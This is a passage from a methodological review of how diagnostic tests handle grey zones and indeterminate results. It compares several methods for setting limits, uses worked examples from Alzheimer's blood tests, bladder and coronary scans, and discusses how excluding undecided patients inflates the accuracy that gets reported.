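TG-ROC and the Coste–Pouchot method define the scores that are good enough for an answer, and the grey zone is the rest. Landsheer's method, the uncertain interval, defines the grey zone directly. It plots the distributions of scores among ill and healthy patients, scaled to equal area, and finds the point where the two curves cross. A score at that point is equally common in both groups, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

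The procedure then widens the interval from the crossing point. At each step, it treats the crossing point as a cut-off and calculates sensitivity and specificity for only the patients inside the interval. When both are 50%, the test is no better than chance for those patients, but the interval is tiny, so by default the procedure widens it until both reach 55%. For the muscular dystrophy data, Landsheer allows 60%, and the interval contains 20% of the women.

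Scores in the uncertain interval carry little usable information. Landsheer's 2016 study used a model to estimate whether prostate cancer had broken through the capsule of the gland in 380 men. The uncertain interval held 143 men, and a cut-off at the crossing point would have classified 55% of them correctly. TG-ROC at 95% withheld an answer for 200 men, of whom a single cut-off would have classified 63% correctly. Some of those 200 had scores that still distinguished fairly well between men whose cancer had broken through and men whose cancer had not.

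Landsheer describes a decision at the crossing point as no better than a coin toss, but this is true only when half the patients are ill. The likelihood ratio there is 1, so the test result leaves the probability unchanged, at 36% for the women in the sample. In a screening programme where 1% are carriers, the probability would stay at 1% and a negative answer would be right 99 times in 100, but the uncertain interval method would still withhold that answer. Landsheer defends the method by arguing that referral preselects patients, so the probability in a clinic is often closer to 50% than the population figure suggests. This argument is reasonable for a specialist clinic but not for screening.

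The method can also fail on strong tests, because the scores of patients with and without the condition overlap very little. In Landsheer's simulations, which used 1,000 patients per run, one of the strongest tests had no usable interval in 49% of runs.

Shinkins and colleagues proposed a related rule, which withholds an answer when a test result changes the odds by less than a factor of two in either direction. The rule left 11% of the children undecided with the white blood cell count and 27% with procalcitonin. It gave no lower limit for C-reactive protein and left 54% undecided.

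### Why the chosen accuracy does not hold for the decided patients

The three methods give these results for the 209 women:

| Method | Fixed in advance | Women without an answer | Carriers among women with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TG-ROC | Sensitivity and specificity of 95% | 53% | 52% |
| Coste and Pouchot | Probability of 5% after a no and 95% after a yes | 42% | 42% |
| Uncertain interval | Sensitivity and specificity of 60% inside the interval | 20% | 36% |

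A forced decision at the best single cut-off would be right for 83% of the women and wrong for 17%. TG-ROC reduces the wrong answers to 5% of all women, but only 42% get a right one. About half get a right answer with the Coste–Pouchot method, and about 70% with the uncertain interval.

Greiner's group claimed that TG-ROC guarantees a sensitivity and specificity of at least 95% if users count only the results outside the zone. It doesn't. Of every 100 carriers, 5 score below the lower limit, 31 fall in the zone and 64 score above the upper limit. The 5 missed carriers are 5% of all carriers, but only 69 of the 100 get an answer, so sensitivity among them is 64/69, or 93%. Of every 100 non-carriers, 30 get a no, 65 get no answer and 5 get a false yes. Specificity among the decided is 30/35, or 86%. For each group,

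error rate among decided patients = error rate fixed in advance / share of the group that gets an answer

The grey zone removes only women whom one of the two original cut-offs had classified correctly. All the errors remain, and they make up a larger share of the smaller group. The same thing happened with the prostate data, where TG-ROC at 95% gave a sensitivity and a specificity of about 89% among the 180 men with an answer. The documentation of *UncertainInterval*, Landsheer's software package, gives these figures separate names because sensitivity is no longer a property of the whole test once the zone's scores are left out.

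The Coste–Pouchot method falls short here too. Among the women who get a yes or a no, sensitivity is about 85% and specificity about 95%, instead of 91% and 97%. (The two labels appear to be swapped in Landsheer's table.) Landsheer puts the probability of having the condition at 90% after a yes and 7% after a no, but the requirements were 95% and 5%.

The probability after a yes depends only on the women above the upper limit, so leaving out the middle cannot by itself change it. The shortfall comes from the conversion. A likelihood ratio of 34 combines a sensitivity of 91% with a specificity of 97% at the same cut-off, but the method sets the lower limit by sensitivity and the upper limit by specificity. At the upper limit, specificity is 97% as planned, but many carriers score below that limit, so sensitivity there is far less than 91% and the ratio is less than 34. The *greyzone* function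 avoids the conversion by calculating the probability beyond each candidate cut-off directly, so the requirements hold in the sample used to set the limits.

Prevalence among the women who get an answer shifts because the zone removes unequal shares of carriers and non-carriers. Creatine kinase levels vary widely among carriers but little among non-carriers, so a zone where the two groups overlap covers a larger share of non-carriers. TG-ROC withholds an answer from 65% of non-carriers but only 31% of carriers. As a result, carriers make up 36% of all the women but 52% of those with an answer. If levels varied more among non-carriers, prevalence among those with an answer would tend to fall. The uncertain interval removes about a fifth of each group in this example, so prevalence stays at 36%.

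### Fixing a cost, an error rate or a coverage

Machine-learning researchers usually treat the two kinds of error together and set the limits by optimization. Franc and colleagues distinguish three versions of the problem:

- Fix the cost of an abstention and minimize the total expected cost. This is the version that Chow's rule solves.
- Fix the highest acceptable selective risk, which is the error rate among decided cases, and decide as many cases as possible.
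- Fix the lowest acceptable coverage and make the selective risk as low as possible.

All three lead to the same kind of rule, which decides the cases with the lowest expected loss and withholds an answer on the rest. They differ only in how they find the limit between the two groups.

The invented model shows how they can coincide. If every error counts the same, the better answer is no for scores of 2%, 10% and 20% and yes for 60% and 90%. Deciding the safest cases first gives:

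| Scores decided | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 10 | 2% |
| 2%, 10%, 90% | 80% | 40 | 5% |
| 2%, 10%, 20%, 90% | 90% | 60 | 6.7% |
| All | 100% | 100 | 10% |

A maximum selective risk of 5%, a minimum coverage of 80%, and any abstention penalty between 0.1 and 0.2 of an error each lead to the second row.

A target of 5% applies to the average risk of a wrong answer. Patients who score 10% or 90% each have a 10% chance of a wrong answer, twice the target, but the 500 patients at 2% bring the average down. Keeping every patient's risk at or below 5% requires a limit on individual risk, and only the patients at 2% would then get an answer.

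A coverage target can also fall between two rows. To decide exactly 85% of cases, the rule would have to decide 50 of the 100 patients at 20%, chosen at random. The proof by Franc and colleagues allows for this random choice, but it would be hard to explain to the 50 patients left without an answer. With a finely graded score, ties are rare and the problem mostly disappears.

The choice between the three versions matters most when the mix of patients changes. Suppose the numbers of patients at 20% and 60% both double, to 200 each. With the abstention cost or the error rate fixed, the model decides the same 800 patients as before, and coverage falls from 80% to 67%. With coverage fixed at 80%, it must also decide 160 of the patients at 20%, and the selective risk rises from 5% to 7.5%. A coverage target suits a clinic with a fixed number of follow-up appointments, but more patients are misclassified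 in months with more borderline cases.

Medical laboratories use coverage targets too. *Approach for developing interpretative cut‐points during implementation of a plasma p‐tau217 assay* (Algeciras‐Schimnich, 2025) describes how the Mayo Clinic chose limits for a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. The test measures p-tau217, a form of the protein tau that rises as the disease develops. The clinic tried combinations of sensitivity and specificity on 427 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. It settled on 92% sensitivity and 96% specificity, which kept intermediate results to 20% or fewer. A competing assay could match that sensitivity and specificity only if 39% of results were intermediate, which helped the clinic choose between the products.

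### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. With two labels, ill and healthy, the set can contain one of them, both or neither. The procedure needs a calibration group of patients with known diagnoses whose data were not used to train the model.

For each calibration patient, the developer calculates how poorly the patient's data fit the correct label. A simple measure of this strangeness is one minus the model's probability for that label. If the model gives a new patient a 30% probability of being ill, the label "ill" has a strangeness of 0.7 and "healthy" has 0.3. The developer chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and keeps every label for which more than 10% of calibration patients were at least as strange. If 12% of calibration patients had a strangeness of 0.7 or more and 45% had 0.3 or more, the developer keeps both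 labels, and the answer is that either is possible. If only 6% had a strangeness of 0.7 or more, the answer would be "healthy" alone.

Over many patients, the set leaves out the true label in about 10% of cases. This guarantee requires new patients to come from the same population as the calibration group, but it doesn't require bell-shaped distributions or a good model. A poor model satisfies it by answering "both" very often.

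The guarantee covers all answers together, including answers of "both", which always contain the correct label and so never count as errors. If 20% of 1,000 patients get both labels and the overall error rate is 10%, all 100 errors fall among the 800 patients with a single label. Their error rate is 100/800, or 12.5%. A doctor who assumes that 90% of single-label answers are right overestimates their accuracy, because the 90% includes the 200 answers that don't choose between the labels.

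Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, give the general formula. An empty set always counts as an error, so

error rate of single-label answers = (overall error rate − share of empty answers) / share of single-label answers

If 5% of the patients had empty sets and 20% had both labels, the single-label answers would be wrong in 5/75, or 6.7%, of cases. A hospital can make this estimate before it knows any of the new diagnoses, because it needs only the chosen error rate and a count of each kind of answer. The estimate is approximate when the calibration group is fixed, and it becomes more accurate as the group grows. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used several formulas, none of them correct for this setting.

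They interpret an empty set as a sign of an unfamiliar case and a set with both labels as a sign of an ambiguous one. The first interpretation depends on the measure of strangeness. With the simple measure above, a patient at exactly 50% has a strangeness of 0.5 for both labels. If few calibration patients were that strange, both labels are excluded and the set is empty, even though the case is as ambiguous as possible.

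Changing the chosen error rate doesn't always produce more single-label answers. As the rate rises, some sets with two labels shrink to one, but some sets with one label shrink to none. On a data set of 1,055 chemicals, one simple conformal predictor never gave a single label to more than about 40% of cases. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method designed to give more single-label answers at the same overall error rate, and tests it on image classification and multiple-choice questions. In the example with 1,000 patients, raising the share of single-label answers from 80% to 90% would lower the error rate among those answers to 11.1%, because the same 100 errors would be spread over 900 answers.

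An overall error rate of 10% can also include a much higher rate among the ill, who are usually the smaller group. A variant called Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each label separately, so the guarantee holds for both ill and healthy patients. Applied to a single blood marker with an error rate of 5% for each label, it gives the same limits as TG-ROC. It rules out "ill" below the score that 95% of ill patients reach, and "healthy" above the score that 95% of healthy people stay under. Scores in the grey zone get both labels. If a strong test reverses the order of the limits, scores between them get neither label, which is called an empty set. As with TG-ROC, the error rate among decided cases can exceed 5%. For example, 5 errors among 69 decided carriers give a rate of 7%, as the formula predicts.

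### Why the same test can have different zones

*A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests* lists what determines the width of a zone: the distance between the average scores of ill and healthy people, the variability of the scores, and the risks of error that the user accepts. For TG-ROC at 95%, with bell-shaped distributions that have the same standard deviation, the relation is

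width = 3.29 × standard deviation − distance between the averages

If the averages are two standard deviations apart, the zone is 1.29 standard deviations wide. Suppose half the variance is measurement error and the rest is real variation between people. Averaging four independent readings then cuts the measurement part to a quarter, and the zone narrows to 0.60. Stricter requirements widen the zone. *Cut-points and gray zones* (Hazan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of p-tau217 in which the share of people in the zone ranged from 13.5% to 41.0%, depending on how strictly the researchers set the limits.

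Even when the limits are fixed, the share of patients who fall between them varies from group to group. Keshavan, Wiltshire and colleagues (2026), in *The Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis and Plasma Phospho-Tau217 (ADAPT) study stage 1*, tested a p-tau217 assay called Lumipulse in British patients with symptoms. With limits of 0.153 and 0.422 picograms per millilitre, 19.4% of results were indeterminate in patients whose reference standard was a spinal fluid analysis, compared with 34.2% in patients whose reference standard was a brain scan for amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in Alzheimer's disease.

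Once the limits are fixed, the indeterminate share depends only on the blood levels, so the reference standards can't have directly caused the difference. *Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis and Plasma Phospho‐tau217 (ADAPT) Stage 1* (2025), an earlier conference abstract by the same team, shows that the results came from different people. The 257 patients in the spinal fluid group had an average age of 63, and 60% were positive. The 76 in the scan group had an average age of 68, and 83% were positive. The blood levels of positive and negative patients were also closer together in the scan group, with a median fold change of 3.9 instead of 6.8, so more people had levels in between.

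A reference standard affects the grey zone when researchers use it to set the limits, because it determines who counts as ill. Hazan and colleagues report that studies have set the threshold for a positive amyloid scan at values from 13.5 to 24 on the standard scale. Raising the threshold moves people with a little amyloid from the ill group to the healthy one, which can shift both limits of the blood test's grey zone.

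The Mayo Clinic uses the same Lumipulse assay with limits of about 0.185 and 0.325 pg/mL, so a patient with a level of 0.35 would be positive there and indeterminate in London. In *Performance of the Lumipulse plasma p‐tau217 assay*, Algeciras‐Schimnich, Ashrafzadeh‐Kian and colleagues (2025) checked the clinic's limits on 93 new patients who were candidates for an amyloid-lowering drug. Only 10 (11%) had an indeterminate result. Amyloid was still likely in these patients, since 8 of the 10 had it, compared with 90% of the whole group.

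Limits also depend on chance, more than the size of a study suggests. At a sensitivity of 95%, the lowest-scoring 5% of ill patients set the lower limit. That is about eight people in the ADAPT spinal fluid group, about four carriers in the muscular dystrophy data and two or three of Greiner's dogs. Different scores in a few of them would have moved the limit. Researchers who then measure sensitivity on the same patients find 95% because they chose the limit to give that result, and sensitivity in the next sample will often be lower.

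ADAPT's second group is a better test because it was not used to set the limits. The positive predictive value fell from 96% in the spinal fluid group to 91% in the scan group, though it should have risen because a larger share of the scan group was positive. Differences in the patients and the reference standard may explain some of the fall, and with only 13 negative scans, a few people can change the figure a lot. Biswas, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, states in *Diagnostic devices with intermediate/gray zone output* that, as a safeguard, developers need to fix both limits before the clinical validation study begins.

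## What leaving out indeterminate results does to reported accuracy

After running a validation study with fixed limits, researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity from a two-by-two table, but a test with a grey zone gives three kinds of result. They can leave out the patients with indeterminate results, add them to the positives or the negatives, or count them as errors. Each choice produces a different accuracy from the same data.

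A blood test for Alzheimer's disease that the FDA cleared in May 2025 shows how much leaving out indeterminate results can change reported accuracy. The test divides the blood level of p-tau217, measured with the Lumipulse assay, by that of β-amyloid 1-42. A ratio of 0.00370 or less is negative, and a ratio of 0.00738 or more is positive. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* labels anything in between indeterminate and states that doctors should consider these patients for further testing.

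The clinical study covered 499 people aged 52 to 93, most of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. The reference standard was an amyloid brain scan for 152 of them and a spinal fluid test for the other 347.

| Result | Amyloid present | Amyloid absent | All | Share with amyloid | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 201 | 18 | 219 | 91.8% | 10.7 |
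| Indeterminate | 49 | 49 | 98 | 50.0% | 0.96 |
| Negative | 5 | 177 | 182 | 2.7% | 0.03 |
| All | 255 | 244 | 499 | 51.1% | |

The grey zone contains 19.6% of the patients. Its likelihood ratio is 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.36), so a result in the zone is almost uninformative.

### Five ways to count the same 98 patients

Researchers who want a single sensitivity and specificity have to put the 98 patients somewhere. There are five simple options:

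| How the 98 patients count | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 97.6% | 90.8% | 94.3% of 401 |
| As positive | 98.0% | 72.5% | 85.6% of 499 |
| As negative | 78.8% | 92.6% | 85.6% of 499 |
| As errors | 78.8% | 72.5% | 75.8% of 499 |
| As correct | 98.0% | 92.6% | 95.4% of 499 |

All five rows are arithmetically right, but they answer different questions.

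Accuracy figures that leave out the 98 patients with indeterminate results show a doctor how reliable the firm results are. Of the 206 people with amyloid who got a firm result, 201 tested positive, and of the 195 people without amyloid who got one, 177 tested negative. These figures don't measure the chance of getting a firm result, which is about four in five.

Counting the 98 indeterminate results as positive gives the blood test's accuracy for a clinic that orders a brain scan for everyone whose result isn't clearly negative. The clinic would scan 317 of the 499 patients. It would miss only 5 people with amyloid, but 67 of the scans would find no amyloid.

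Counting indeterminate results as negative shows how the test would perform in a clinic that acts only on positive results. That clinic would miss 54 people with amyloid, 49 of whom had an indeterminate result. A clinic that intends to follow up indeterminate results with further testing would miss the same people if nobody arranged it.

When indeterminate results count as errors, accuracy is 378 in 499, or 75.8%. This is the chance, before a patient gives blood, that the test alone will give the right answer. The last row describes the blood test combined with a follow-up, assuming that every patient with an indeterminate result attends and that the follow-up is never wrong.

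The first row looks so good because it combines the strengths of two incompatible policies. Its sensitivity is close to the 98.0% from calling the whole zone positive, and its specificity is close to the 92.6% from calling the whole zone negative. A doctor with only the three categories of blood result can't have both, because to catch the 49 people with amyloid in the zone, the doctor must also call the 49 people without it positive.

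The two middle policies have the same accuracy, 85.6%, only because the zone contains equal numbers of people with and without amyloid. If 20% of the people tested had amyloid, and each group produced the three results in the same proportions as before, accuracy would be 89.9% with the zone called negative and 77.6% with it called positive. Giving all 98 patients in the zone the same answer also discards information, because it ignores whether their ratios lie near the bottom of the zone or near the top. The table can't show how well a single cut-off inside the zone would do, because that depends on the individual ratios.

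### What a reader can recover from a published figure

A reader who knows what share of ill patients got an answer can undo the exclusion. The lowest sensitivity consistent with the data counts every undecided ill patient as missed:

lowest sensitivity = sensitivity among decided cases × share of ill patients with an answer

The Lumipulse test gave a positive or negative result for 206 of the 255 people with amyloid (80.8%), and it was correct for 97.6% of those 206. Its sensitivity across all 255 is therefore 78.8% if every undecided case counts as missed and 98.0% if every one counts as detected. The same calculation for people without amyloid gives a specificity between 72.5% and 92.6%. If a study publishes only the figures for decided patients, readers cannot work out these ranges or tell whether the test answered everyone or only four patients in five.

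The FDA helpfully published all six counts. Its summary also gives a predictive value, a frequency and a likelihood ratio for each result, so the indeterminate patients appear as a separate group. A doctor can use the likelihood ratios for a patient whose starting probability of amyloid differs from the study's 51%. If that probability is 20%, a positive result raises it to about 73%, an indeterminate one leaves it at about 19%, and a negative one lowers it to under 1%.

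The table doesn't show two kinds of uncertainty. One is invalid results, which the instructions say occur when a protein level lies outside the range the assay can measure, so the laboratory can't calculate a ratio. The laboratory repeats the measurement, and if that also fails, the patient has no ratio and isn't counted in any of the three rows.

The other is doubt about patients' true amyloid status. The spinal fluid test that served as the reference standard for most of the patients also has a middle band, which its maker labels "likely positive". The table has only two columns, amyloid present and amyloid absent, so anyone in that band had to be put in one of them or left out of the study. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, recommends a third column when the reference standard is also indeterminate for some patients.

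### A scan for bladder cancer

In the Lumipulse study, the zone took similar shares of people with and without amyloid. Often it doesn't. Shinkins and colleagues work through a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, in patients whom doctors were investigating for bladder cancer:

| Scan result | Cancer present | Cancer absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
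| Negative | 8 | 497 |

Inconclusive scans made up 15% of the total, but only 7% of the patients with cancer had one, compared with 17% of those without. Leaving them out would have made the scan look nearly perfect, with a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity that rounds to 100% and a positive predictive value of 99%.

The study tested whether the scan could replace flexible cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder with a thin camera. Because missing a cancer is serious, patients with an inconclusive scan would still need a rigid cystoscopy, just like those with a positive scan. Shinkins and colleagues therefore count inconclusive scans as positive. Sensitivity then rises from 94% to 95%, but specificity drops to 83% and the positive predictive value to 58%.

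They regard 58% as a much more realistic picture of the scan's accuracy than 99%. It is the right figure for a hospital planning its cystoscopy lists, because the hospital would examine 242 patients and find cancer in 140. But quoting 58% to a patient with a clearly positive scan would be falsely reassuring, because 130 of the 131 patients with that result had cancer. It would also badly frighten a patient with an inconclusive scan, whose chance of cancer is 9%, well below the 20% for the whole group.

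Leaving out the middle row distorts sensitivity and specificity, but not the positive predictive value. The 99% figure is correct for the patients it describes, and including the inconclusive scans wouldn't make a clear positive less trustworthy. But sensitivity is calculated over all the patients with cancer, and specificity over all the patients without it, including those whose scans were inconclusive. The scan clearly identified 130 of the study's 148 cancers, or 88%, although a sensitivity of 94% suggests that it finds 94 of every 100.

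Readers also need the undecided share separately for ill and healthy patients. The scan's sensitivity could be no lower than 88%, because few of the inconclusive scans came from patients with cancer. Multiplying the 94% sensitivity by the overall share of conclusive scans, 85%, would put that minimum at 80%.

Five scans failed for technical reasons, and the researchers excluded them from the accuracy figures. Shinkins and colleagues accept this because the failures were unrelated to cancer and the study reported their number and causes. They would list invalid results and their causes separately from the three-row table. Simel's group, which proposed such tables in 1987, put failed tests in the same middle row as borderline results. Separating them is more useful because failed tests and borderline results usually need different next steps.

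When a test has several grades, the choice of which ones count as positive can matter even more. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of magnetic resonance imaging for torn knee cartilage that used a five-point scale. The scan's specificity ranged from 47% to 94%, depending on which grades the researchers counted as positive. Reporting both figures shows a surgeon how much the scan's apparent accuracy depends on the middle grades.

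### Yield and effectiveness

Some researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity only from patients who got a definite result, but also report the yield so that readers can see how many were left out. The yield, which machine-learning researchers call coverage, is the share of all valid results used in the calculation. It is 80.4% for the Lumipulse test and 85% for the bladder scan.

Effectiveness is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all patients, and it combines the two:

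effectiveness = yield × accuracy among decided cases

Counting undecided cases as errors gives the Lumipulse test an accuracy of 75.8% (80.4% of 94.3%). The bladder scan's effectiveness is 84%, compared with an accuracy of 99% among patients with a conclusive scan.

Widening a grey zone biases accuracy upward and effectiveness downward. With a forced cut-off of 20%, the invented model is right for 840 of its 1,000 patients, so its accuracy and effectiveness are both 84%. Withholding an answer at 10% and 20% raises accuracy among decided patients to 91% but lowers effectiveness to 64%. If the model also withholds an answer at 60%, accuracy rises to 97% and effectiveness falls to 58%. A developer who reports only accuracy can therefore improve it by giving fewer patients an answer, while one who reports only effectiveness has no reason to withhold an answer, even when a wrong one would be dangerous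 and a second test is available.

Reporting both avoids this, although Shinkins and colleagues doubt that it is enough. Readers may find the extra figure unfamiliar and remember only the sensitivity and specificity. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, usually include only those two as well. Guideline writers may then use a pooled estimate that does not show the exclusions disclosed in the original papers.

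### Counting undecided patients as errors

The strictest remedy is the intention-to-diagnose rule, which counts an indeterminate result as a false negative if the patient is ill and as a false positive if the patient is healthy. For the Lumipulse test, this adds 49 to the 5 false negatives and 49 to the 18 false positives, which gives the sensitivity of 78.8% and specificity of 72.5% in the table's fourth row. For the bladder scan, the rule gives a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 83%.

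Published descriptions of how to count undecided patients sometimes swap false positives and false negatives. Landsheer describes undecided ill patients as false positives and undecided healthy ones as false negatives, which is impossible because a false positive is by definition a healthy person. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) make the same mistake in one sentence of *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, but state the rule correctly a few lines later.

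The name is modelled on the intention-to-treat rule for drug trials, which keeps patients in their randomly assigned group even if they never take the drug. Dropping them would leave two groups that no longer differ by chance alone. A diagnostic study that drops indeterminate results has a related problem, because the remaining patients are no longer the ones the researchers set out to test. According to the radiology guide, they may be an unrepresentative set of extremes, made up of clearly ill and clearly healthy people.

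The largest demonstration of the rule's effect comes from coronary CT angiography, a scan that looks for narrowed arteries in the heart. Parts of an artery can be impossible to assess, especially where calcium has built up in the wall. Most such results are invalid rather than indeterminate, but the counting problem is the same. *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013), a dissertation based on a 2012 paper Schütz wrote with two colleagues, covers 120 studies that compared the scan with conventional angiography in 10,287 patients. Only 26 of them, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to build both a two-row and a three-row table.

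In those 26 studies, the pooled sensitivity fell from 98.2% when unassessable scans were left out to 92.7% under the intention-to-diagnose rule. The likelihood ratio of a positive scan fell from 9.1 to 4.4, and that of a negative scan rose from 0.02 to 0.09. The scan is mainly used to rule out narrowed arteries, so the rise in the negative ratio matters more than it may appear to. If half the patients have narrowed arteries, 2% of those with a negative scan have them when the ratio is 0.02, and 8% when it is 0.09.

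The effect can be much larger where unreadable images are common. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* examined candidates for a new aortic valve, and 78 of their 285 vessels were unreadable. Including these vessels cut the accuracy from 87% to 66% and the positive predictive value from 56% to 27%. The negative predictive value stayed at 95%, as would be expected if the researchers counted the unreadable vessels as positive. If they did, the percentages imply that fewer than ten of the 78 had a significant narrowing. Doctors could still use the scan to clear a patient whose vessels were all readable and normal, but they would send many others for an invasive examination that found nothing.

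### Does the rule go too far?

The intention-to-diagnose rule counts undecided patients as negative if they were ill and as positive if they were healthy. No clinic could follow this as a policy, because it would need to know already who was ill. Tossing a coin for each of the 98 undecided Lumipulse patients would classify about 49 of them correctly and bring overall accuracy to around 86%, compared with 75.8% under the rule. The rule therefore gives lower bounds for sensitivity and specificity, which the EQUATOR Network calls the "worst-case scenario". Counting every undecided patient as correct gives the upper bounds.

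A lower bound is useful when someone has an interest in making a test look good, but it can mislead a doctor who uses it to interpret a result. Under the rule, the Lumipulse test would have 201 true positives and 67 false positives, a positive predictive value of 75%. In fact, 92% of people with a positive result had amyloid. The rule also implies that 23% of people with a negative result have amyloid, while the actual share was 2.7%. The figures differ because the rule adds 49 false positives and 49 false negatives for people who never received those results.

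*Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a meta-analysis of individual patients' data, counted non-diagnostic scans as false positives or false negatives when estimating predictive values. These estimates are cautious for a doctor deciding whether to order a scan. A doctor who already has a readable scan should expect its result to be more reliable than the estimates imply.

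Ma and colleagues make a different, statistical objection. They treat the unassessable results as missing data and ask what the test's sensitivity would have been if none had been missing. They assume the results are missing at random, meaning that ill patients with a missing result would have tested positive as often as ill patients with a result, and likewise for healthy patients. If this holds, leaving out the missing results does not bias sensitivity or specificity, whereas counting them as errors lowers both.

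Ma and colleagues simulated 5,000 meta-analyses of 30 studies each, with a true sensitivity of 70%, a true specificity of 90%, and a tenth of results missing among both ill and healthy patients. Excluding the missing results gave nearly unbiased estimates. The intention-to-diagnose rule underestimated sensitivity by 12.6% and specificity by 11.9%, and its confidence intervals almost never contained the true specificity. When results were missing twice as often for healthy patients as for ill ones, exclusion still gave the right sensitivity and specificity but overestimated prevalence by nearly 10%, which also distorted the predictive values. To correct for this, Ma and colleagues propose a model that estimates prevalence together with sensitivity and specificity.

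For the 26 coronary studies, the model gives a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 87.5%, while the intention-to-diagnose rule gives 91.7% and 76.2%. Which pair is closer to the truth depends almost entirely on what one assumes about the indeterminate results.

The assumption is reasonable for some invalid results. If a freezer fails and destroys 300 of the invented model's 1,000 samples at random, the sensitivity among the other 700 will still be about 85%. The assumption is also reasonable for a contaminated urine sample, one of Ma and colleagues' examples. It is less clearly reasonable for a heavily calcified artery, which might have been hard to classify even with a sharper image.

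A grey zone violates this assumption by design, because the score itself determines who gets no answer. In the invented model, 40 ill patients fall in the grey zone, 20 with a score of 10% and 20 with a score of 20%. The forced cut-off of 20% would catch half of them, but it catches 150 of the 160 ill patients outside the zone, or 94%. Leaving out the zone therefore raises the apparent sensitivity from 85% to 94%, only because it removes the patients on whom the model does worst. Ma and colleagues say that intermediate and indeterminate results can count as non-evaluable, but their defence of exclusion doesn't apply to results that are missing because they were close to the cut-off.

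In *Intention-to-diagnose and distinct research foci in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), Evans, Pennello and colleagues defend the principle of keeping everyone in the analysis. They hold that following it means separating equivocal results from invalid ones and handling each kind appropriately. On this view, keeping everyone in the analysis does not require counting every non-answer as a mistake.

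### When the undecided patients have a next step

The worst case is also unfair to a test when patients with indeterminate results go on to have a second one. It counts all 98 indeterminate Lumipulse results as errors, which gives a sensitivity of 78.8% and a specificity of 72.5%. If all 98 patients had a brain scan, and the scan was always right, the two tests together would reach a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 92.6%, and about 400 people would avoid a scan.

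The strength of this objection depends on how many patients have the follow-up scan. Suppose that half of the 98 never have it and go untreated, and that people with and without amyloid are equally likely to miss it. Specificity stays at 92.6%, because leaving people without amyloid untreated is correct. Sensitivity falls to 88%, roughly midway between the best case and the policy of calling the whole zone negative. A developer who wants to include the follow-up in the reported accuracy therefore needs to show how many patients attended it and how accurate it was, and the label's advice that doctors should consider further testing doesn't establish either.

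Reported accuracy can also depend on the equipment used. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing* pooled individual patient data and conservatively counted non-diagnostic scans as errors. According to the paper, this lowered the scan's sensitivity and specificity. Most of the non-diagnostic results came from 14 studies that used older scanners with fewer than 64 rows of detectors. A hospital with a newer machine would probably have fewer unreadable scans, but it can't adjust the pooled figures without knowing how many of the errors were wrong readings and how many were unreadable scans.

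Coronary CT still outperformed the two functional tests, an exercise electrocardiogram and a nuclear scan of blood flow. The worst-case assumption was useful here because the conclusion held even though the assumption worked against CT. If CT had done worse, it would have been unclear whether the reason was its accuracy or its unreadable images.

The intention-to-diagnose figures are thus best reported as one end of a range, beside the three rows they come from. Where the two ends are close, it hardly matters how patients with indeterminate results are handled. For the Lumipulse test, the ends are about 20 percentage points apart on both measures, so a reader needs to know what happens to these patients before judging the test.

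### How often studies report the middle row

Most diagnostic studies once failed to report adequately whether they had inconclusive or missing results. Shinkins and colleagues gathered 22 systematic reviews, published between 2005 and 2011, that had checked how well such studies followed a reporting guideline called STARD. Only 400 of the 1,156 studies covered (35%) reported this adequately, and the share varied from 0% to 66% between reviews. Some of that spread may reflect how strictly the reviewers read the guideline, since few of them explained what they accepted as adequate.

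The coronary studies had the same weakness. According to Landsheer, 109 of the 120 had scans or parts of scans that nobody could evaluate, but usable reports of the problem were rare. In 20 studies, it was unclear how the researchers had got from unreadable parts of an artery to a result for the whole patient. Because a scan covers several vessels, they could either treat a patient with one unreadable segment as unassessable or ignore that segment and judge the patient by the rest.

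These surveys describe older studies, and the guideline has changed since. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) explain the current version in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, and the EQUATOR Network also publishes it item by item. Under item 15, authors should state how they handled indeterminate results on both the test under study and the reference standard. Cohen and colleagues encourage authors always to report how often such results occurred and why, along with any failures to complete the test. They note published frequencies of up to 40%.

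The guideline doesn't prescribe one way to count indeterminate results. Authors may ignore them, report them but leave them out of the accuracy figures, treat them as a separate category, or reclassify them all as errors or as correct answers. According to the guideline's explanation, ignoring them can bias the estimates unless they occur at random, and clinical practice can guide the choice. Its model example, a study of ultrasound and CT in children with suspected appendicitis, counted indeterminate results in children who had appendicitis as negative, and so as missed cases.

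A study could satisfy the wording of item 15 just by saying that it excluded 98 indeterminate results. But a reader couldn't calculate the range of possible sensitivities without also knowing how many of those 98 patients were ill. Shinkins and colleagues ask for a three-row table split by disease status, a plot of the raw scores for ill and healthy patients with the limits marked on it, and a flowchart that accounts for everyone eligible. If authors exclude valid inconclusive results, they should also publish the accuracy with those results included.

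A three-row table would take up only a few lines in a journal, and it would let readers who disagree with how a study counted indeterminate results count them differently. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension of the STARD guideline, covers diagnostic studies of artificial intelligence, where the same problem arises if a model has a reject option, meaning it may abstain. For such a model, the equivalent of the FDA's table would show abstentions separately for ill and healthy patients, and cases the software could not process would be listed outside the table.

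## Ambiguous patients removed before the test is evaluated

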